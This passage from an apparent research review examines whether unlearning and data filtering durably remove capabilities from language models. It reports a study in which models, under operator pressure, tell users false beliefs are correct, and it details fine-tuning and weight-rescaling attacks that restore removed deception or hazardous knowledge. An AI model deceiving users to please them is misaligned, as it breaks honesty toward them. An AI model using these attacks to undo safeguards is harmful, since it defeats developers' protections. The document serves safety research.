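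They propose rewriting the forget set in many different forms before unlearning. With varied questions and 50 steps of gradient ascent, the names did not return in their tests. The model also forgot sooner, which better preserved its answers about the other authors. Those answers scored 0.41 instead of 0.10 on a word-overlap measure.

The evidence for wording as the main cause is strongest on this benchmark, where the questions follow rigid templates. It is weak on the WMDP and Potter datasets, where the likeness scores of the most and least related text differ by less than 0.05. The finding still matters for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a filter that blocks training data on a forbidden subject would let through data that only shares its form.

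### Unlearning a habit of deception

Splitting the forget set works for facts because one fact doesn't reveal another. But a few examples may teach a habit to any model, so success on unseen questions doesn't prove that an old habit survived unlearning. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, faced this problem when they tried to remove a behaviour and then measured how fast it returned.

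The behaviour Tang and Khanna studied was telling users that a wrong belief was right. When asked neutrally which Australian town Japan bombed in February 1942, one of their models answered Darwin. They then gave it a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that made keeping the user happy its main objective. When the user guessed Sydney, the model said that was correct. They count this as deception because the same model gives the true answer without that pressure.

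They collected such cases automatically by asking each model thousands of questions with and without the pressure, and keeping those where the model answered honestly without it and falsely with it. A smaller share came from prompts that told the model to play a role, such as a company's spokesman. They trained a low-rank adapter on 500 cases, one per step. The models were QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 (R1-Distill below).

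NPO lowers the probability of the deceptive answer but does not specify a replacement. QwQ often dropped the false claim but kept the flattering tone, telling one user that their intuition was "so close to the truth!" R1-Distill still answered a quarter of the test questions deceptively. This was partly because NPO damps its own updates as the deceptive answer becomes less likely. On answers of about 500 tokens, with the usual β of 0.1, the updates fade once each token is roughly 15% less likely than before. For 450 of the 500 steps, only the retain term still had any effect. Weaker damping worked well on QwQ, but it left R1-Distill writing fluent text that did not answer the questions.

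A second method, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to give the same neutral answers under pressure that it gave to prompts without the pressure. This nearly eliminated the deception, but the models also learned to ignore their system prompts in general. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%.

Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, keeps the same honest answers but starts the reasoning with a short note that the user or operator wants agreement and that this should not change the answer. It also trains on harmless system prompts, such as requests to keep a secret. The table gives the results for QwQ.

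| QwQ-32B | Judged deception | Secrets kept, out of 30 | System instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% |
| PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% |

Five hundred steps reduced deception from two-thirds of the test questions to about 1%, and PACT did almost no harm to the rest of the model. Counterfactual distillation looked just as harmless on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, because those tests contain no system prompts.

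### Ten steps back

Tang and Khanna then fine-tuned the unlearned models on ten deceptive answers, one per step. The next table reports the flag rate, which is the share of questions where an automatic matcher found the false claim in at least one of three answers. This measure is cruder than judged deception and somewhat higher, because it includes honest mistakes and false alarms that a judge later discards.

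| Model and method | Before the attack | After ten pairs from the forget set | After ten pairs from unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 1.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill, counterfactual distillation | 4.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| R1-Distill, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The original models had flag rates of 71.1% and 63.1% on the same questions, so ten steps returned deception to about its original level, and sometimes above it. The attacker also doesn't need the original forget set.

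Removing the behaviour therefore took fifty times as many steps as restoring it. Removal didn't need 500 different examples, though, since 90 flattery examples reduced judged deception to 0.3% in another run on QwQ.

It is harder to say whether the habit had survived in the weights. As a control, Tang and Khanna gave the original QwQ the same ten pairs from the forget set, and it then gave in on 44% of the questions where it had not done so before. The comparable figure for the unlearned model is 65.2%, because the 78.8% comes from a different set of pairs. The unlearned model therefore seems to have relearned deception more easily than the original learned new cases of it.

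But the two percentages cover different questions. The 65.2% is for all of them, while the 44% is for the 29% that the original model had resisted, which are presumably the hardest. If the unlearned model also gave in on 44% of those, it would reach 65.2% overall by giving in on about 74% of the rest, which is quite possible. The comparison therefore overstates the savings, meaning how much easier relearning is than first learning. The original QwQ is also a poor substitute for a model that never had the habit, because it already deceived users on most questions. This flaw may bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

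Tang and Khanna also found that a simple classifier could still detect from the models' internal state whether the pressure was present, with 93 to 99% accuracy. In a late layer, the state for pressured prompts had moved to the opposite side along the direction that separates pressured from unpressured prompts. They infer that unlearning added a late correction, which a few steps of training can cancel. That may be right, but the classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show that the habit survived, because any model that processes its system prompt should encode whether the pressure is present.

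Ordinary training did not undo the removal. After 100 steps of training on the model's own honest answers to neutral questions, the flag rate for counterfactual distillation was 2.2% on QwQ and 5.8% on R1-Distill, barely above the rates before this training. This was a gentle test, though, because nothing in those answers rewarded agreeing with a user, and it did not cover PACT. Refusal is often less durable, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken it badly.

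### Rehearsing the attack

The best-known attempt to make a removal last is tamper-resistant training, or TAR, which simulates attacks during unlearning. At each step, the training software runs a short attack on a temporary copy of the weights. It then calculates which change would restore the good behaviour in the damaged copy and applies that change to the real weights. Over many steps, this should produce weights on which the attack no longer works.

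Tang and Khanna added a version of this to counterfactual distillation, with 16 simulated attack steps for every real one. They then attacked the resulting model with pairs from the forget set.

| Attack on the hardened model | QwQ flag rate | R1-Distill flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| 10 pairs, at the simulated learning rate | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 pairs, at twice that rate | 11.0% | 12.6% |
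| 10 pairs, at three times that rate | 72.9% | 49.5% |
| 25 pairs, at the simulated rate | 85.7% | 24.3% |

The defence works against the attack simulated during hardening and against similar attacks. An attacker can defeat it by raising the learning rate or, on QwQ, by using 15 more examples. On R1-Distill it withstood more examples but failed at 50 pairs. Simulating 32 attack steps instead of 16 did not help on QwQ at 25 pairs. When hardening used TAR's default simulated attacker, which takes four simpler steps, ten pairs reversed the removal just as they did without hardening.

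The protection also slowed each training step from 1.5 seconds to about 15 and made QwQ worse at following system instructions and keeping secrets. Its compliance with system instructions was 70.6%, compared with 89.4% for an unhardened model trained on the same data, and it kept 2 of 30 secrets, compared with 20. Training against a mixture of learning rates cut the success rate of the fastest attack on QwQ to 37.7%, but this version also failed to keep more than half of the secrets in a smaller test. Nobody has yet combined the hardening with PACT, which might avoid some of these losses.

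### Flatter minima and minor components

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a cheaper idea. Instead of minimising the error L at the current weights θ, it minimises the worst error within a small distance ρ:

the largest L(θ + δ) for any change δ no longer than ρ

After NPO, the forgetting tends to depend on the model's exact weights, so a small change undoes it. SAM instead looks for weights where small changes make little difference. According to the 2026 survey, NPO with SAM matches TAR's resistance to relearning with much less computation, and also helps against jailbreaks. Xiao and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent. SAM sometimes slightly reduced how much the model recovered, but often also somewhat weakened its general ability.

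Xiao and colleagues look for the weakness in the directions that unlearning changes. A model's internal states vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. They found that unlearning mainly moves the states along the few dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of this movement. In a simplified model of training, the share that relearning recovers along direction k after T steps is about

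1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps for the same recovery. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the dominant directions when it calculates the forget error, so that more of the change falls on the minor ones.

They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking takes parts of the network thought to store facts and trains them to give outputs unrelated to their old ones. CIR removes the dominant directions from each weight update. The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, using the split test described above.

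| Method | MMLU | Target questions after unlearning | Target questions after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU and MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The last row is impressive because relearning brought back little and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge. But most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU lowered the final score by another 5.6 points when added to CIR, and by less than one point when added to RMU alone. In a check that ignored the same number of middling or random directions instead, the model recovered to about 37%, so the choice of directions seems to matter.

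Their formula predicts slow recovery along the minor directions, not permanent loss. They argue separately that an attacker's updates along these directions would largely cancel out, so even a long attack could not rebuild them. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, and the history of such defences is a reason to wait for independent tests.

### Several hundred steps

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have consistently undone the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only around several hundred steps. If a defence lasts through several rounds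 of fine-tuning, the model usually loses much of its general knowledge and fluency.

The tests behind that estimate date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't cover the newest methods. No independent test since then appears to have shown a post-training defence lasting longer, but this may be because nobody has tested the 2026 methods thoroughly. *TamperBench* (2026), an open toolkit, should make such testing easier because it runs many kinds of attack and automatically searches for their most damaging settings.

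The settings matter because the step count depends on the attack as much as on the model. Tang and Khanna merged the low-rank adapter from counterfactual distillation into QwQ's main weights, as a developer would before release. Merging shouldn't noticeably change the model's answers. Before merging, ten pairs from the forget set had raised the flag rate to 65.2%. After merging, ten pairs left it at 2.2% and 3.3% in two attempts, while 25 pairs raised it to 88.3%. A tester who stopped after ten steps would have passed the merged model and failed the unmerged one, although the two behaved alike.

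Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, explain that the same function can be written with different weights. For example, multiplying one matrix by eight and dividing its partner by eight may leave every output unchanged, but training steps will then move the model differently. They also construct a simple model that learns the target answers in a single step even though its internal state has no statistical connection to them. The speed of relearning therefore doesn't prove whether the information had been removed.

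Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers ran them for much longer or during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied gradient ascent on medical text during pretraining. This made the medical knowledge harder to add through later fine-tuning than it was when unlearning took place after pretraining.

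## Withholding a capability during training instead of removing it afterwards

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data, so the model never learns from it, whereas unlearning begins after the model has already learned the material. Anyone who later wants the withheld capability has to teach it to the model, which should take more training than restoring one that was unlearned. How much more depends on what the model learns from the rest of its training data.

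### Biology that the model never read

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. If a document contained two or more of these terms, a small classifier determined whether to drop it. More than 90% of documents skipped the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

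The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models were trained twice on some of the remaining text to replace what was removed. Their scores on general tests outside biology did not fall.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about the withheld subjects. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted throughout the attack, which ran for up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards they tested could withstand. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which, much like RMU, scrambles the model's internal state on forbidden text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking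 but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about hazardous biology.

A model can score 46% on the biology section of WMDP, the usual test for this, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The team had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%, which is only slightly higher. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

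Filtering doesn't stop someone from putting the missing information in the prompt. Filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with such passages defeated every defence in the study.

The attack used 305 million tokens, equal to 0.055% of the model's pretraining data, and a single learning rate. A longer or better-tuned attack might have succeeded, so the 305 million figure is not an estimate of how much training the model would need to relearn the capability.

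### Filtering word by word

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much training a model needs to relearn a withheld capability. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous capabilities, so they withheld medical knowledge as a stand-in for them and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

Dropping whole documents is a crude way to withhold medicine. Only about 23% of the documents in their training data had no medical words at all, and in the documents that a classifier labelled as medical, about half the words were about something else. A filter of this kind throws away useful text and still lets medical sentences through. Rathi and Radford therefore trained a small classifier to label individual tokens, and dealt with the medical ones in two ways:

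- Masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but skips them when calculating the model's error. The model reads them but gets no practice at predicting them.
- Removal also replaces each one with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The filtered models' lack of medical knowledge was measured by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation the filtered model had used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

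Delaying filtering until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other requests.

The attack fine-tuned the model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, compared with RMU, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal, 3 times as many after masking and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. RMU took the fewest tokens to undo even though it initially left the model with about three times the prediction error of token removal. Most of that disappeared within a couple of steps.

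Marosi and Antal estimate that recovery in these experiments took less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens. Larger filtered models are further behind their unfiltered counterparts, but they need a smaller share of their original training to catch up. A 7,000-fold deficit is a smaller obstacle than it sounds because fine-tuning doesn't have to repeat the training that produced the rest of the model.

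### Hiding the answers but leaving them in the text

The experiments by Marosi and Antal help explain how both trends can hold. They withheld skills by masking chosen tokens, which left the text intact but gave the model no feedback on those tokens. In chess, where each token was a move, they masked the replies to check, which made up about 7% of all positions. They also trained models on SMILES, a notation for molecules as strings of characters, and masked the digits that mark where a ring of atoms closes. In web text, they masked verb forms that must agree with a subject ("is" or "are") and, for a 7-billion-parameter model, the names of capital cities.

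A chess model with 64 million parameters that was never trained to reply to check still learned to distinguish good replies from bad ones, but not that it had to reply. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model trained with nothing withheld. The legal reply it rated most likely matched the human player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the other model and 30% by chance.

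Models trained only on games without checks ranked the human's reply to a check first in 65 to 68% of cases, compared with 68 to 71% for fully taught models. They had evidently learned most of what they needed from ordinary positions rather than from reading such replies in the text.

A simple formula describes what happens when training keeps only a fraction f of the withheld answers. Let L be the model's error on everything else, which falls as training progresses. The odds of a legal reply are then

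odds(L, f) = f × odds(L, 1) + (1 − f) × odds(L, 0)

where odds(L, 1) belongs to a fully taught model and odds(L, 0) to a never-taught one at the same stage. In chess, this predicted the results of partial withholding closely with no adjustable parameters. In most of the other domains, the predictions were good only after fitting.

The never-taught model's odds were about 13% of the fully taught model's early in training and about 1.4% later. A withheld skill therefore falls further behind as the rest of the model improves, which fits the growing deficit that Rathi and Radford measured.

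More advanced chess models needed fewer tokens to learn the withheld skill. The most advanced needed less than 1% of the tokens that learning it from scratch takes, not counting the preparatory steps. To test whether trained models simply learn anything quickly, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by relabelling the moves according to one fixed scramble, so that the "right" answer to each check became an arbitrary token. The scrambled rule is just as predictable as the real one, and models with random weights learned the two with almost the same number of tokens (within 6%). Trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one.

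Much of the saving therefore came from knowledge related to the real skill, but some of it did not. At the most advanced checkpoint of the smallest models, the scrambled rule took 11 to 13 times as many tokens to learn as the real one. The real rule took less than 1% of the tokens needed to learn it from scratch, so even the scrambled rule, which was meaningless, took only about a tenth of the tokens it would have needed from scratch.

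The performance of a fully taught model at the same stage was the best predictor of how much training a model would need to learn a withheld skill. Each time the fully taught model's odds of success rose by a factor of 2.7 beyond the target level, the training needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in molecules. Among models that scored close to the minimum, a model's own score correctly predicted which of two would need less training 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while the fully taught model's performance did so 85% of the time. A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may therefore need little or much more training to pass it.

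The pattern held at 7 billion parameters. Two copies of the model trained from the last checkpoint learned the withheld capitals with 1.1% and 1.8% of the tokens needed when starting from random weights. Copies trained from the three earliest checkpoints didn't reach the target level during the attempt.

Marosi and Antal also filtered whole documents about the programming language Rust down to 3% of their normal share. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered one. Further training on unfiltered text closed half of that gap within 9.4 million tokens, of which only about 21,000 were Rust. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy, so relearning took 2.1% as many tokens as learning from scratch.

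That figure understates how much Rust the filtered model needed, because the filter had let through 259,000 Rust tokens earlier. Counting those, the filtered model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered one had at the same accuracy. Small leaks seem to matter in general. Chess models that had seen 3% of the withheld answers later needed only a quarter as much training as models that had seen none.

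The ability to write working Rust code took longer to recover. At the start, 18% of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 500 million more tokens of ordinary text, the figures were 37% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Never taught, or taught and then removed

To compare withholding with removal directly, Marosi and Antal took fully taught chess models and removed the skill of replying to check in four ways: further training without feedback on those replies for 8 million tokens, the same for 64 million tokens, gradient ascent, and a method like RMU. They then retaught the skill and compared how much training this took with how much a never-taught model needed when starting from the same probability of a legal reply. They ran similar experiments with molecules and web text.

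| Withheld or removed skill | Tokens needed if never taught, relative to taught and removed |
|---|---|
| Replying to check in chess | 5 to 20 times |
| Closing rings in molecules | 4 to 11 times |
| Verb agreement in web text | 0.8 to 2.7 times |

The web-text result is the least informative, because there were only seven comparisons and removal left some of the skill in place. Models that were never taught the skill scored 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two verb forms, while models that had it removed still scored between 0.61 and 0.74.

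In chess, models could regain the removed skill of responding legally to check without further training on it. When models that had unlearned it through gradient ascent resumed ordinary training, still without feedback on replies to check, their preference for legal escapes over moves that left the king in danger rose to between 81 and 91% within 12 steps. This preference changed by less than three percentage points in models that had never been taught the skill. When training supplied a tenth of the withheld answers, 51 of 52 models that had once had the skill regained it, and half of the 52 had already done so during the preparatory steps. Of the 13 never-taught models, 5 learned it.

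These models were small, with at most 163 million parameters in the chess comparison, and each skill was narrow. The biology experiment gave a similar result at a larger scale. Its circuit-breaking models had learned the material before the safeguard suppressed it, and they lost their protection much sooner than the filtered models.

In one counterexample, a skill was harder to restore than to teach for the first time. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news stories into four categories, then made it unable to tell two of them apart. Relearning the distinction took about 252 steps. A copy that had never trained on the news task took 75, and one with random weights didn't learn it within 1,000. The comparison is uneven, though, because the never-taught copy was also bad at the other two categories (34% correct, compared with 96% for the unlearned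 model), so it had no skill at those to preserve.

### Training against medicine from the start

A model trained on filtered data can still piece together some of the withheld subject from what remains. O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by adding documents full of false biology at the end of training. This seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but it was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

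Glarou and Jaggi had more success with gradient ascent. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the top ones, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the most medical quarter of the removed text less likely under the model. These steps used three to five times the normal learning rate. The extra steps added about 2% to the computation.

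The training software had to keep separate running averages of past updates for the two kinds of step. When the two kinds shared the same averages, the finished model looked far worse at medicine, but the first few steps of an attack erased nearly all of the extra deficit. Sharing the averages also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

As in the earlier medical experiments, the attacker fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

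| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppression steps raised the cost about twentyfold over document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with each increase in size. But both numbers are tiny next to the original training. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 20.6 billion for the largest. As shares of that:

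- document filtering: 0.10 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0005%
- with suppression steps: 2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.010%

Each attack step used 40,960 tokens, so the twentyfold gain means an attack takes about 51 steps instead of two or three. The extra steps would be little additional work for an attacker with a suitable dataset.

The 51 steps do not restore a model's medical knowledge. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also measured each model's error in predicting the correct answers to medical questions. Before the attack, the error of the model with document filtering was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. By the time it had caught up on PubMed papers, the gap had grown to 1.54, so it had learned nothing useful for answering the questions. The gap for the model with suppression steps shrank from 5.33 to 2.32, which was still large. A few steps may mostly teach a model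 how medical papers are written, including their standard phrases and layout.

After a longer attack, equal to 0.08% of its pretraining (about 16 million tokens), the largest model still answered medical questions less well than the model with document filtering alone. But it did no worse than the token-filtered model, so on this measure the suppression steps had lost their advantage over that simpler method. The study covers one subject and one pretraining run per model, so the growth with size is promising but far from established.

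### Changing the weights without changing the model

All of these comparisons depend on the assumption that the speed of relearning reflects the knowledge a model contains. Rosati and colleagues challenge that assumption using the models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

They applied their matrix rescaling to attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Attention multiplies the model's internal state by two weight matrices to produce "queries" and "keys", then uses only the products of queries and keys. Multiplying every query weight by a number α and dividing every key weight by α therefore leaves those products unchanged.

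Suppose α is 8. Each query weight is now eight times as large, so a given change to it has an eighth of the effect on the output. Its gradient is therefore an eighth of what it was, and plain gradient descent moves it an eighth as far. Together, the smaller steps and their smaller effect make the queries change 64 times more slowly in terms of the original weights, while the keys change 64 times faster. The rescaling takes a single pass over the weights and needs no data.

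They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models directly on 1,173 WMDP biology questions, and kept 100 others for testing.

| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 (unchanged) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
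| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling the filtered model's weights let it learn its training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. Rescaling the unfiltered model's weights in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the hazardous biology. The rescaling hadn't changed its answers before the attack. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance in the original study is an artefact of how the weights happened to be scaled.

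That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. On unseen questions, which are a better test of knowledge, rescaling reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6. With only 100 test questions and three runs, it is uncertain whether any gap remains. The comparison also rescales only the filtered model. An attacker could rescale the unfiltered model too, and the experiment doesn't include the setting that would make that model learn fastest. A fair comparison would use the best attack on each model.

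The attack also lasted only 293 steps of four questions each, compared with up to 10,000 steps on scientific papers in the original study. It used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, whereas most attackers would use Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates and should be less sensitive to rescaling. The three runs differed only in the order of the questions.

Still, the result undermines any claim of tamper resistance that rests on one attack against one version of the weights. The effect can be much larger than it was here. In the BERT-Tiny experiment, rescaling one unlearned model didn't change what it could do, but cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25, well below the 75 that the never-taught model needed in its original form. Because an attacker can rescale a model with almost no effort, slowing relearning in this way is no defence.

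### Why the recovery figures don't line up

The results in this section appear to differ by orders of magnitude. In one study, a filtered model resisted 305 million tokens of further training, while in another, a filtered model recovered the withheld capability after 0.10 million.

| Study | Model and its training | Test of recovery | Training used or needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Questions on hazardous biology | Resisted 305 million tokens (0.055% of pretraining) |
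| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion parameters, about 36 billion tokens | Predicting PubMed papers | Under 0.2% of pretraining |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters, 20.6 billion tokens | Predicting PubMed papers | 0.0005% of pretraining, or 0.010% with suppression steps |
| Marosi and Antal, chess | Up to 431 million parameters | 60% probability on legal replies to check | 0.10 to 0.78% of learning from scratch |
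| Marosi and Antal, Rust | 7 billion parameters, about 3.9 billion tokens | Half of the lost accuracy on Rust terms | 2.1% of learning from scratch |

The percentages have different denominators. Most of the studies divide by the total number of tokens used in pretraining, but Marosi and Antal divide by the number a new model would need to reach the same level. The 9.4 million tokens in the Rust experiment are 2.1% by their method and about 0.24% of that model's pretraining tokens. The second figure would be smaller if the model had been pretrained for longer, even if relearning Rust took the same number of tokens.

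Their 7-billion-parameter model was also trained on only about half a token per parameter, which is very little by normal standards. The biology models were trained on about 80. Marosi and Antal found that general progress makes withheld skills easier to acquire, so a fully trained model might have relearned Rust with less additional training.

The tests of recovery differ even more. A model could learn to predict medical papers without getting better at answering medical questions, so the figures of 0.10 million and 305 million tokens measure recovery of different things. The attacks also differed, because in both medical studies the attacker tried a range of learning rates and kept the best one for each model, while the biology models were attacked with a single rate. The rates Rathi and Radford chose were 15 to 50 times as high as that single rate. Larger models usually need lower rates,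 so this doesn't prove that the biology attack was weak.

Finally, the withheld targets differ in how much the rest of the training data supports them. A model can learn something about answering a check from nearly every ordinary chess move, and the model trained with masked capitals could still read them in the text. A laboratory protocol that appears only in a few deleted papers may have no such support. The chess figures are therefore a poor estimate of what it would take to teach a filtered model that protocol, though they may be a fair guide for a hazardous skill that consists mostly of ordinary biology.

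## Why the costs differ

Restoring a lost skill or habit has usually taken less training than removing it did, in one case fifty times less. Five compatible explanations account for much of this gap, but each leaves some of the evidence unexplained.

### One route or every route

To install a skill, a trainer needs one method that works. To remove it, she needs every affordable way of bringing it back to fail. Task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a score δ with the help of a model's weights, makes this precise. For an attacker who can afford programs of up to b bits:

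- the skill is available if some program of at most b bits scores δ or more
- the skill is gone if every program of at most b bits scores less than δ

This contrast follows from Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definitions, though they do not draw it. One working program is enough to prove that the skill is available. Proving by testing that it is gone would mean running every program up to b bits long, or about 2^(b+1) programs. For 4,358 bits, the length that brought Olmo3-32B to 72% on grade-school maths, that number has about 1,300 digits.

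Most of those programs are nonsense, so testers try the few attacks that look promising and hope that the rest would fail too, but the untried attacks often work. For example, some collapsed models resisted jailbreaks but not a little fine-tuning.

This argument depends less on whether a behaviour is being added or removed than on how widely the change must hold. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests is adding a behaviour, but her task is harder than an attacker's because she wants the refusals to hold under every prompt and after any fine-tuning, while the attacker needs only one way around them. A short program can also take a lot of computation to run, as when a single maths problem took two million attempts, so a short route to relearning does not by itself mean that relearning takes little computation.

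Someone removing a capability also doesn't have to close the routes to it one at a time. Data filtering keeps many of them from opening, and overwriting the weights with random numbers closes them all at once. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why removers can't do something drastic and why the route back is so often short.

### What earlier learning saves

One reason for the short route is that material is usually quicker to learn a second time. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), measured this on himself. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed how long he took to learn the same lists again. His measure, savings, is the share of the original work that he no longer had to do:

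savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

Ebbinghaus measured savings, the share of the original learning time saved when relearning the same material. He excluded the time spent reciting from the original learning time. Savings were 58% after 19 minutes, about a third after a day and still about a fifth after a month. The measure can detect memories too weak for the learner to recall.

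Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found a related effect in a small neural network. They taught it 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary strings, then five new pairings, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on some of the old pairings, the others at first improved almost as much. This happened even when they retrained it on only ten of the 100, although random pairings give no information about one another.

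Their explanation is that the network stores each pairing across many weights, and that learning the five new ones had shifted those weights. Retraining on ten old pairings pushes the weights back towards their former values, which suit the other 90 as well. For a simpler network with no middle layer, they calculated how much an untouched pairing should improve at first, as a fraction of the improvement in a retrained one. If n pairings are retrained, the fraction is

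0.25n / (1 + 0.25(n − 1))

The 0.25 is the average overlap between the weight changes that two random pairings require. The formula gives 94% when n is 50 and 77% when n is 10. Stone and Jupp (2007) later proved that such recovery becomes more likely as the number of weights increases.

The tests that split a forget set are much the same experiment on a larger scale. Fine-tuning on 80% of a list of dates restored most of the other 20%. The old calculation doesn't transfer directly, though, because it assumes random damage to the weights, and the damage from unlearning is targeted.

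In October 2026, Zhou's *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* reported much smaller relearning savings. Zhou taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. For each fact, one copy of the model read the fact itself, a second read about Myrorak and zoridium in separate sentences that never linked them, and a third learned the wrong element. All the copies then trained on the same stream of unrelated new facts.

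After 100 steps of that stream, when forgetting was greatest, Zhou trained the copies on the original facts. Copies that had previously learned a fact reached 90% probability on the right answer about 0.69 steps sooner than copies that had been trained only on its parts. A new fact took 3.7 to 4.0 steps, so the earlier learning saved about 18% of the steps. Learning a wrong answer to the same question gave no advantage, which suggests that the saving came from having learned the fact rather than from practice with the question.

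Even the 18% may include some memory that the model had never lost. When relearning began, the copies that had known a fact still favoured the right answer slightly more than the others did, which shortens the time they need to reach any fixed level. But they still improved faster on a second measure, which subtracts the starting level.

Savings after deliberate unlearning are often far larger. In the chess experiments, never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned the skill and lost it, which amounts to savings of 80 to 95%. Several differences could explain the gap:

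- Zhou's control had already met the name and the answer, so the 18% counts only the link between them. Many unlearning studies have no such control. But the never-taught chess models had also read the withheld moves, so this can't explain the chess result.
- A fact that takes four steps to learn leaves little to save. Relearning takes at least one step in practice, which limits savings to about three-quarters.
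- The chess models had practised their skill throughout a long training run, while Zhou taught the facts in 500 to 750 steps.
- Unlearning tends to push down everything in the forget set in the same way, so undoing one shared change can release all of it. Zhou's facts faded as the model learned many unrelated ones, which leaves no single change to undo.

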